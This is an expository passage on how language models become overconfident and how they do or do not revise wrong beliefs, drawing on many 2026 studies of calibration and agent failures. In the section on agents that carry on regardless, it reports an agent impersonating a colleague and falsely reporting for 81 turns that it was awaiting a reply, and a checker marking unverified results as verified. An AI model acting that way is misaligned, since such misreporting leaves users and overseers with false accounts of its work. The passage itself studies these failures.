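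Researchers also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each wrong answer given with at least 90% confidence has a squared difference of at least 0.81, so a low Brier score limits how many such errors there can be.

### What overconfidence costs

If a system takes 10,000 actions, each with a stated confidence of 99%, its operators would expect about 100 errors based on that confidence. If the system is right only 90% of the time, it will make about 1,000.

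Correcting the stated confidence could change which of those actions the system takes, though it would not make any of them right. Suppose one error is as bad as having to ask a person 20 questions. The system should then act alone only when the chance of an error is below 5%. At a stated confidence of 99%, it always acts, and its 1,000 errors are as bad as 20,000 questions. If it stated its actual accuracy of 90%, it would always ask, and would need only 10,000 questions. The same problem affects any cautious learner that uses its own estimate of risk to decide when to ask.

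Unlike the coin learner, which kept its credences from one toss to the next, a model with fixed weights and no memory starts every session from the same beliefs, so a correction helps only in the session where it is made. If a false belief affects one request in 10,000 and the model handles a million requests a day, it makes 100 errors a day, or 36,500 a year, until the developer changes the model. A halving learner with a prior weight of one in a million makes at most 19 mistakes in total, but if it restarted for each of a million users, it could make 19 million.

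Some errors are random slips rather than the result of a fixed belief, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models groups of four closely related tasks that people find easy. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged only 85.8% on a score that requires success on all four tasks. Independent slips at those rates would produce a score between 85% and 92%, so they could explain the result without any lasting false beliefs. Asking again can often fix a slip, but a model with a false belief stored in its weights is likely to repeat the same answer.

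### How networks become too sure

The 2017 paper *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo and colleagues, made overconfidence a standard topic in machine learning and is the usual reference for *temperature scaling*, a simple correction. Before a network assigns probabilities, it gives each possible answer a score called a logit, and the gap between two logits is the log-odds between those answers. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number. With two possible answers, dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 99.99% into 99%. The leading answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

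This kind of correction depends on the data used to choose the number. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues for the finding that corrections made after training work poorly under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

Also in 2019, Hein and colleagues proved that one common type of network becomes almost certain far from its training data. Its basic unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so the network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each one. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading logits change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows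 without limit and the confidence approaches 100%.

For example, suppose the gap between two classes is 0.5 nats at some point, which gives a confidence of 62%, and grows in proportion to distance. At ten times the distance, the confidence is 99.3%. At 28 times, the odds exceed a million to one, although the network has learned nothing about inputs of that kind. By contrast, the cautious agent that asks its mentor about unfamiliar inputs becomes less willing to act as distance increases. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, which read words from a fixed vocabulary and rescale their internal signals at each layer.

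In language models, much of the overconfidence comes from training. Xie and colleagues tracked two image classifiers and the language model Llama 3 8B. In all three, calibration error reached its lowest point early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The standard training objective rewards a network for putting more probability on the labelled answer, even after it gets that example right. One of the image classifiers ended up almost as confident on the examples it had been unsure about early in training as on the rest. After training on hard school science questions, Llama 3 8B got 81% of new ones right with a calibration error of 17 points, which corresponds to an average confidence of about 98%.

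Turning a text predictor into an assistant has a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Together, instruction tuning and the chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the model, raised accuracy by about 5 points on average but calibration error by about 16. For Gemma 3 4B, calibration error rose from 6 points to 42.

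They also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they measured it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 1.5 points by one method.

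The researchers labelled each of a question's four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong and the model had not necessarily chosen them. The extra confidence therefore came from the label, not from any reasoning behind the answer. A model that checks its own work in the same conversation may therefore be too lenient. Presenting the answer as the user's reduces the problem without retraining.

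### Recent models on hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and its calibration error, measured as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. When the exam first appeared, models typically got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. In November 2026, the top-scoring entry got 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the next got 46.5% right with an error of 20.

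The top entry's calibration error could be lower only because it got more answers right, not because its confidence became more cautious. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its calibration error, so the top entry's average confidence is at most about 94%. The limit is almost the same for an entry near the bottom of the table, which got 5.4% right and had an error of 89 points. A model that always claimed 94% confidence would produce both results, with its calibration error falling by 50 points as its accuracy rose.

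The second entry is different, because its average confidence can be at most about 67%. The third has almost the same accuracy, 46.4%, but a calibration error of 51 points. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they recognize their own errors. The leaderboard also has a new entry for Sonnet 5.5, which got 46.1% right, but no calibration error for it.

The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives leaderboard results from February 2026 for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and an error of 46 points, and GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49 points.

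Models look more overconfident on the exam than they are on ordinary questions, because the organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed or had answered no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam of only those 100, its calibration error would be 90 points. The effect should be strongest for the models the organizers used to filter questions and weaker for later ones.

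Mistakes in the answer key can also make a confident right answer look like a confident error. A 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to the encyclopedia article. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale, released a version it had corrected over the previous year.

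In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, most of them from 2025, on six sets of questions that nobody had selected to stump current models. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident about logic puzzles and about spotting false answers, but all except the smallest were underconfident about school science and reading comprehension. The researchers left out 54 answers in which a model replied "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which may make the models look slightly more confident than they were.

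The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, the model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so scoring doesn't require waiting for outcomes or relying on a small sample. With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the models were too cautious, with average confidence of 80.5% and an actual probability of 92.0%.

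Psychologists call this pattern the *hard–easy effect* and also find it in people. It appears whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. The models are therefore most overconfident on the questions they most often get wrong.

On LifeEval, the five models that the researchers classed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average confidence of 53.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 66.5% and an accuracy of 52.8%. The hard–easy effect was more than four times as strong in the chat models. Those models gave 91% of their LifeEval confidences in multiples of 5%. The highest values on that scale are 95% and 100%, so a model using it cannot express the difference between a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-million risk of being wrong.

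LifeEval tests difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Nobody can reliably predict a death to within a year, and a model can infer from the question that the margin is narrow. Detecting that a subject is unfamiliar is harder, because a model may lack the knowledge that would reveal its mistake.

### Which calibration methods survive a change of subject

Several research groups tested in 2026 whether better calibration on one kind of question carries over to another. With temperature scaling, it often does not. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the method to calibrate four models on general questions, then tested them on exam-style questions. Calibration error rose for two models and fell for the other two. Llama 3.1's error fell to 2 points when the calibration and test questions came from the same source, but on the exam-style questions it was 25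 points, compared with 18 without temperature scaling.

Jin and colleagues' own method, CALM, trains the model on correct answers while adjusting the training objective so that predictions on other inputs spread their probability more evenly. This adjustment doesn't require correct answers for those inputs, so it is less likely to fit the quirks of one dataset. CALM reduced calibration error on all four models after the change of subject, though the results for two of them varied considerably between training runs. It also lowered the accuracy of one model, Mistral 7B, from 60% to 52%. *Label smoothing*, an older method that trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, performed poorly when the researchers trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on another, with calibration errors of 30 to 100 points.

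Xie and colleagues found that models are better calibrated early in training. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model from that stage and penalizes the later model for moving too far from the copy's predictions. They trained Llama 3 8B on easy science questions and tested it on common-sense questions, where the method halved the calibration error from 25.4 points to 12.5. That is still almost twice the model's error on easy science questions without the method, so EUA-Cal only partly offset the effect of changing the subject.

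Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of several attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training compares this with the actual outcome. Swapping these two training targets raised the 30-billion-parameter model's calibration error on trivia questions from 11.1 points to 25.6.

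Training used only mathematics, yet calibration also improved on graduate-level science and trivia. Rewarding the same model only for right answers increased its calibration error on all three sets of unfamiliar questions. The weakest result was on SimpleQA, where the calibrated model still had a calibration error of 39.9 points and an accuracy of 5%, but near-certain errors became much rarer. Its Brier score of 0.214 means that at most 26% of its answers were both wrong and given with at least 90% confidence. With rewards only for right answers, the Brier score was 0.936, which means that most answers were near-certain errors.

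The methods so far need questions with known answers at some stage. BASC, introduced in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026), instead uses agreement between a model's own answers. It runs each practice question through the model twice and records only whether the two answers match. From these pairs, it learns to predict agreement from the model's internal state after a single answer, then rescales the predictions using fresh pairs. When the language or type of question changed, BASC's average calibration error was 11.0 points, compared with 17.5 for the probabilities of the words in the answer and 23.6 for the model's stated confidence.

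A simpler variant skips the learning step and only rescales the word probabilities. It did best when the questions stayed the same, but when the researchers moved it from one set of mathematics problems to another, its error was 14.0 points, compared with 10.1 for the original probabilities. Even with 100 extra answers per question, agreement left a calibration error of 14 points on question answering when the questions changed. Zollo and colleagues point out that a model can be consistently wrong, in which case their method treats its consistency as a reason for confidence. A lasting false belief would make a model consistently wrong in this way.

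This table gives calibration errors in percentage points. The studies use different measures of confidence, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Model | Questions used for calibration | Questions used for testing | Error without the method | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Llama 3.1 8B | general | exam-style | 17.8 | 25.1 |
| CALM | Llama 3.1 8B | general | exam-style | 17.8 | 10.5 |
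| EUA-Cal | Llama 3 8B | easy science | common sense | 25.4 | 12.5 |
| CALIBER | 30 billion parameters | mathematics | graduate-level science | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| CALIBER | 30 billion parameters | mathematics | trivia | 29.8 | 11.1 |
| CALIBER | 30 billion parameters | mathematics | SimpleQA | 88.7 | 39.9 |
| BASC | average of several | one language or task | another language or task | 17.5 | 11.0 |

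Another approach is to keep adjusting the model while people use it. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) observe that models are often better at judging answers than at stating their confidence in them. Their method, SECL, prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true, does the same for several alternatives, and compares the resulting probabilities. If the model's stated confidence differs greatly from the result, SECL changes a small number of weights to bring the two closer. These changes carry over to later questions, so the model no longer starts each session with the same confidence.

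The researchers gave four small models 2,000 questions each, first on mathematics, then general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. Calibration error fell by 56% to 78%. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 17 points to 5, and false claims of near-100% certainty disappeared. The researchers had chosen models whose true-or-false judgements were already better calibrated than their stated confidence, so the method may help other models less.

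To save computation, SECL adjusts the model only after an alarm detects a change of subject, and it trained on 6% to 26% of the questions. The alarm goes off when the model becomes less certain in its choice of words. If a model was given questions on an unfamiliar subject and remained just as sure of its wrong answers, the alarm might not go off.

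## Whether large models give up a wrong hypothesis

Even a badly overconfident model makes few mistakes if it drops a wrong hypothesis soon after the evidence turns against it. Most language models have fixed weights during use, so they can respond to evidence only through their *context*, the text of the current session, which includes the instructions, the model's earlier replies and the results of its actions. In laboratory tests, models revise their hypotheses as evidence builds up in the context, sometimes too readily. Agents on long tasks have often ignored such evidence. By September 2026, however, the best model was learning the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need.

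### How evidence adds up in a model's context

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured how many examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about itself, such as whether it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Before each question, they placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character, for example as a psychopath or a nihilist. The first examples barely changed the model's answers, but after a certain number it switched quite suddenly to answering in character.

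A gradual change in log-odds can produce this sudden switch. Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, its usual character and the one in the examples. After N examples, the log-odds in favour of the second are

$$b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here b is the starting log-odds, which is negative if the model initially favours its usual character. The strength of the evidence, γ, is the number of nats that the first example adds. The value of α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the amount added by further examples shrinks. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount, as every toss does on average for the coin learner.

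The model switches when the log-odds reach zero. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, write this tipping point as

$$N^{*}=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

At α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling the log-odds against a hypothesis quadruples the number of examples needed. The table gives the number needed when the first example adds 1 nat.

| α | Examples needed at 10⁶ to 1 | Examples needed at 10¹² to 1 | Effect of doubling the log-odds |
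|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 28 | 2 times as many |
| 0.25 | 33 | 84 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 191 | 763 | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 36,400 | 583,000 | 16 times |

Strong initial confidence therefore leads to more mistakes here than it does for an ideal Bayesian. The model still always switches eventually, because N^(1−α) has no upper limit.

On data not used for fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities and at 0.97 with the observed tipping points. Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's internal activations by adding a fixed pattern associated with a character. This shifted the log-odds by a constant amount, as a different prior would. But they fitted averages over many questions, and the hypotheses were about which character to play, not facts about the world.

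Kowalyshyn and colleagues used hypotheses about a hidden structure instead. They arranged 16 unrelated words in a grid or a ring and gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences in which each word was followed by a randomly chosen neighbour. When they mixed sequences from both arrangements, the model needed more text to learn the grid as the ring's share grew. The fitted starting log-odds were lower for the grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, than for the ring, which takes 64, as they would be under Solomonoff's prior. However, tests of the model's internal activity suggested that it partly inferred the structure and partly copied word pairs it had just read.

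### Reacting too much

Real evidence varies in strength and relevance, and models judge it less well. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug lowers a gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related results, one at a time, and after each one states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The right answer comes from an experiment that the model never sees.

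The study measured each change of mind in decibans, Turing's unit. If a model's updates are the right size, then when it moves by 5 decibans, the actual odds that the hypothesis is true should also differ by 5 decibans. For every model tested, the actual odds changed by less than the model's update. The worst was Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning first, with updates about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less.

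Suppose the coin learner overreacted eightfold. Starting from odds of a million to one in favour of a wrong hypothesis, it would switch when heads led by 5 instead of 35, after an average of 25 tosses instead of 175. But if its favoured hypothesis were true, it would have a 13% chance of abandoning that hypothesis at some point, compared with less than one in a million for the ordinary learner.

Large updates did not lead to accurate final answers. Half of the hypotheses were true, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave them too low a probability overall and scored no better than always forecasting 50%. They still ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. The order of the evidence also affected their answers, although it should not have. Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities, and one trained version made updates close to the right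 size. Another version gave the most accurate forecasts of all but still overreacted to single results by a factor of more than two.

A model's stated views can also change without any experiment. In Geng, Chen and colleagues' *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after debating them with another model, and 72.7% when the other model used factual arguments to persuade it. Reading alone had a smaller effect, with Grok 4 changing 27.2% of its political positions and GPT-5 changing 13.5%. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its choices of action. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, so the figures measure how easily positions change, and some of the changes may have been improvements.

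*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using puzzles with exact answers. In one, the model has a list of possible rules for triples of numbers, such as "each number is larger than the last". Each time it learns whether a triple obeys the hidden rule, it must name every rule that is still possible. The right answer is the list that the KWIK enumeration algorithm would keep.

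Qwen3.5 9B gave a wrong list in 47% of tests where further evidence was redundant and the list should have stayed the same, and in 60% of tests where a correction to earlier evidence should have changed the list. A test counted as failed if any of three attempts went wrong, so these rates are higher than the failure rate for a single attempt. Detailed instructions on how to track the evidence made both rates slightly worse. Training with a reward for correct lists reduced them to 6% and 8%, and the trained model also did much better on a different puzzle, about faults in electrical circuits. The same training can therefore make a model both less stubborn and less fickle.

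### Agents that carry on regardless

In one recorded test, an AI agent had to use a company's chat system to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to introduce a study of 95 other failures in six multi-agent systems. In 68 of these runs, evidence against the erroneous belief or action appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs, had it in context but never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued anyway in 19. One agent assigned to check results described some distances as "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

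The errors typically began about 18% of the way through a run. In 34 runs the agents responded to signs of trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

These figures cover only failed runs. An agent that notices its error and recovers will often finish the task, which keeps its run out of the sample. Agents in general must therefore act on contrary evidence more often than 7 times in 68, but the study doesn't show how much more often. An AI model, Claude, did all the labelling, without a systematic human check. In 59% of the runs that humans had labelled earlier, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label.

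*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers successful runs as well as failed ones. It reports more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on tasks from eight scientific fields. In 68% of the reasoning records, the agent obtained a result and did not use it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in only 26% it revised a hypothesis because evidence had refuted it. Some agents had nothing to revise because their first idea was right, so the 26% is not the share of wrong hypotheses that agents gave up. Here too an AI labelled the records, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested.

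Agents used evidence only slightly more carefully when a task depended on it. They ignored evidence in 60% of the records for tasks such as identifying an unknown substance, compared with 82% for routine procedures. The software around the model made little difference to success, accounting for 1.5% of the explained variation, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. Showing agents the first steps of a successful attempt did not help on the harder tasks, where they improved only when they saw nearly the whole solution.

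An agent may also repeat a failed action without holding any false belief about it. Agent software normally adds each failed call (a command to a tool such as a calendar) and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, instead became more likely to repeat it. The average probability of the call that had just failed, out of four possible calls, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

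To separate the possible causes, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that did not say whether the call had worked. Most of the effect remained, and about 83% of it came from the call's text being in the context, because language models tend to copy recent text. The correct call also became more likely, since it shares most of its wording with the failed one, but the log-probability of the failed call rose by an average of 13 nats more. For these models, the record of a failed call in effect acted as strong evidence for repeating it.

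The cause determines which remedies work. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because a model that always chooses its most likely output will do the same thing again in an identical context. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Within each model family, the larger model was less prone to repetition. Gumaan warns against extrapolating this to much larger models, because the size at which a fitted line predicts the effect will vanish ranges from 20 to 79 billion parameters, depending on which of the six models is left out.

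### When the evidence looks fake

A model that reads the evidence can still dismiss it as a trick. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release, the model refused to accept that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection. The model accused Karpathy of trickery and gaslighting, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Once it could go online, it accepted the date and apologised.

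This suspicion can neutralise any amount of evidence. For example, suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the year is 2024, and assigns a 1% chance that, if it is 2024, the user will present forged documents dated 2025. The first convincing document lowers the odds to 10 to 1. Further documents do not change them, because a user who would forge one document would forge them all. The model ends up assigning a 91% probability that it is 2024 and the user is lying.

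If the model had instead given each document a separate 1% chance of being a forgery, two documents would have shifted the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of 2025. But because a single explanation with a 1% chance covers everything the user could show, any number of documents can together provide at most ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, of evidence.

Evidence from a source that the suspected forger doesn't control can still lead the model to drop its hypothesis. If the model gives a forger only one chance in a thousand of also faking a live web search, one search moves the odds from 10 to 1 for 2024 to 100 to 1 against it. That would explain why Gemini 3 gave up its hypothesis once it was online. But its first mistake was its starting odds. People always use a model after its training data end, so it should expect the date to be later than anything it has read.

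One widely shared conversation cannot show how common the problem is or where it comes from. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind later tested Gemini with 800 prompts asking it to summarise documents dated 2026. They also trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an openly available model. The trained model still doubted the dates when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the training answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own data. So the disbelief came mostly from the answers the model learned to imitate, not merely from a lack of recent data.

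Only about 5% to 10% of the prompts mentioned dates, but Gemini's answers to them produced the disbelief even when the rest of the data came from Olmo. Using Olmo's answers to the date prompts and Gemini's to the rest removed it. Deleting the date prompts had almost no effect, though, because the model picked up the same attitude from Gemini's other answers. To remove the disbelief, the developers would have to train on examples of a model accepting the date.

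In a comment on the team's post, a reader described a more extreme case from AI Village, a project in which AI agents work together over long periods. Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced that a hostile intelligence was manipulating its environment, and wrote of "irrefutable proof". An agent that believes this sees every software fault as further sabotage.

### Games with unstated rules

In these cases, outsiders can only infer what an agent believed. An agent's beliefs are easier to see in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve every game.

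ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, examined 160 recorded games. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, but they failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a false one, and kept acting on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including right ones, but did not commit to them. In one game it noticed that objects moved like mirror images, then went on comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

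Winning could make a false theory harder to give up. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleports the active character. The level was so simple that the false rule worked as well as the true one, so winning did not show which was right. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching places. By then the model's theory had become "click each target to fill it", and the model never recovered.

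Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the May models had scored below 1%. It scored 99.9% in its provider's setup. It also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player who keeps acting on a false rule wastes actions, so Astra must either have dropped its wrong theories quickly or seldom formed them.

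The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with its notes alone and 98.0% with its earlier reasoning as well. So when a model seems unable to learn from evidence, part of the cause can be that it no longer has the evidence or its earlier interpretation of it.

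In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played, and compared 144 successful human games with 119 successful games by language models that had extra software for memory and planning. People accepted 15 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 11 (73%). The models accepted 593 and corrected 451 (76%). With only 15 human cases, the true rate for people could be from about 45% to 92%, so the comparison shows no clear difference. Both rates also leave out players whose false beliefs stopped them from winning.

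Models and people differ far more in how many errors they make than in how often they correct them. The models reached about five wrong conclusions per game, and people about one every ten games. Part of the gap comes from the method, since the models write down explicit claims that researchers can check, while people leave many thoughts unspoken. But people also said much more often that they did not understand, and a player who admits this, like a learner that abstains, has no wrong rule to give up. People did so 79 times without offering any explanation, compared with 29 times for the models.

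Astra's results show that language models can build and correct a theory of an unfamiliar world, although in May it was reasonable to think they could not. The results are weaker evidence about open-ended work, as ARC Prize points out. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals. One failed prediction refutes a false rule, as it did for the halving learner, and the player sees the result of each action immediately. In a laboratory or a business, a failure may be bad luck, the result may take months to arrive, and there may be no clear sign of success. The biology test is closer to that kind of work, and in October 2026 Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still weighed its noisy evidence badly. But that test did not include Astra, and the studies of failed agents used older models. Astra might do well on such work, but its score on these games is not enough to show whether it would.

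### Making an agent test its beliefs

Several researchers have tried to build testing into the software around a model. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and stores what the system learns as explicit rules, each stating that an action has a certain result under certain conditions. A surprising observation can suggest a rule but does not count as evidence for it. The rule can influence predictions and plans only after independent tests in different episodes have supported it. If later observations contradict the rule, the system narrows it, suspends it or finally retires it.

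When an agent succeeds by following a rule, EvoBelief does not count the success as new evidence for that rule. This guards against what happened in ka59, where a lucky win strengthened a false theory. It also causes delay, because the system ignores even a true rule until it has confirmed it, and its experiments use up some of the actions the task allows.

On a set of simulated household tasks, EvoBelief raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. Its advantage shrank when every system could also look up its past actions, with the best rival reaching 72% and EvoBelief 77% on GPT-5.4. A plain record of experience therefore provides much of the benefit. The gap was widest in a simulated reactor laboratory, where agents had to discover numerical laws by experiment. EvoBelief completed 83% of the normal tasks and 58% of the hard ones there,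 while the rival systems completed none. A related system, *EvoSCM* (2026), maintains several competing causal explanations and revises them through experiments, so it does not depend on a single explanation.

Another option is to give the neglected evidence to a separate judge. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge could have caught the error in 74% of their 95 failed runs, though they did not rerun the agents to test this. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of those runs. In most of the others, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it.

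Better credences help only if the agent uses them to decide what to observe next. When Igoe and colleagues asked models to choose which experiment to look at first, the result reduced uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits on average, and their own well-calibrated model did no better than the rest. When they instead used that model's probabilities to calculate which experiment was likely to reveal the most, the first result reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, about two and a half times as much.
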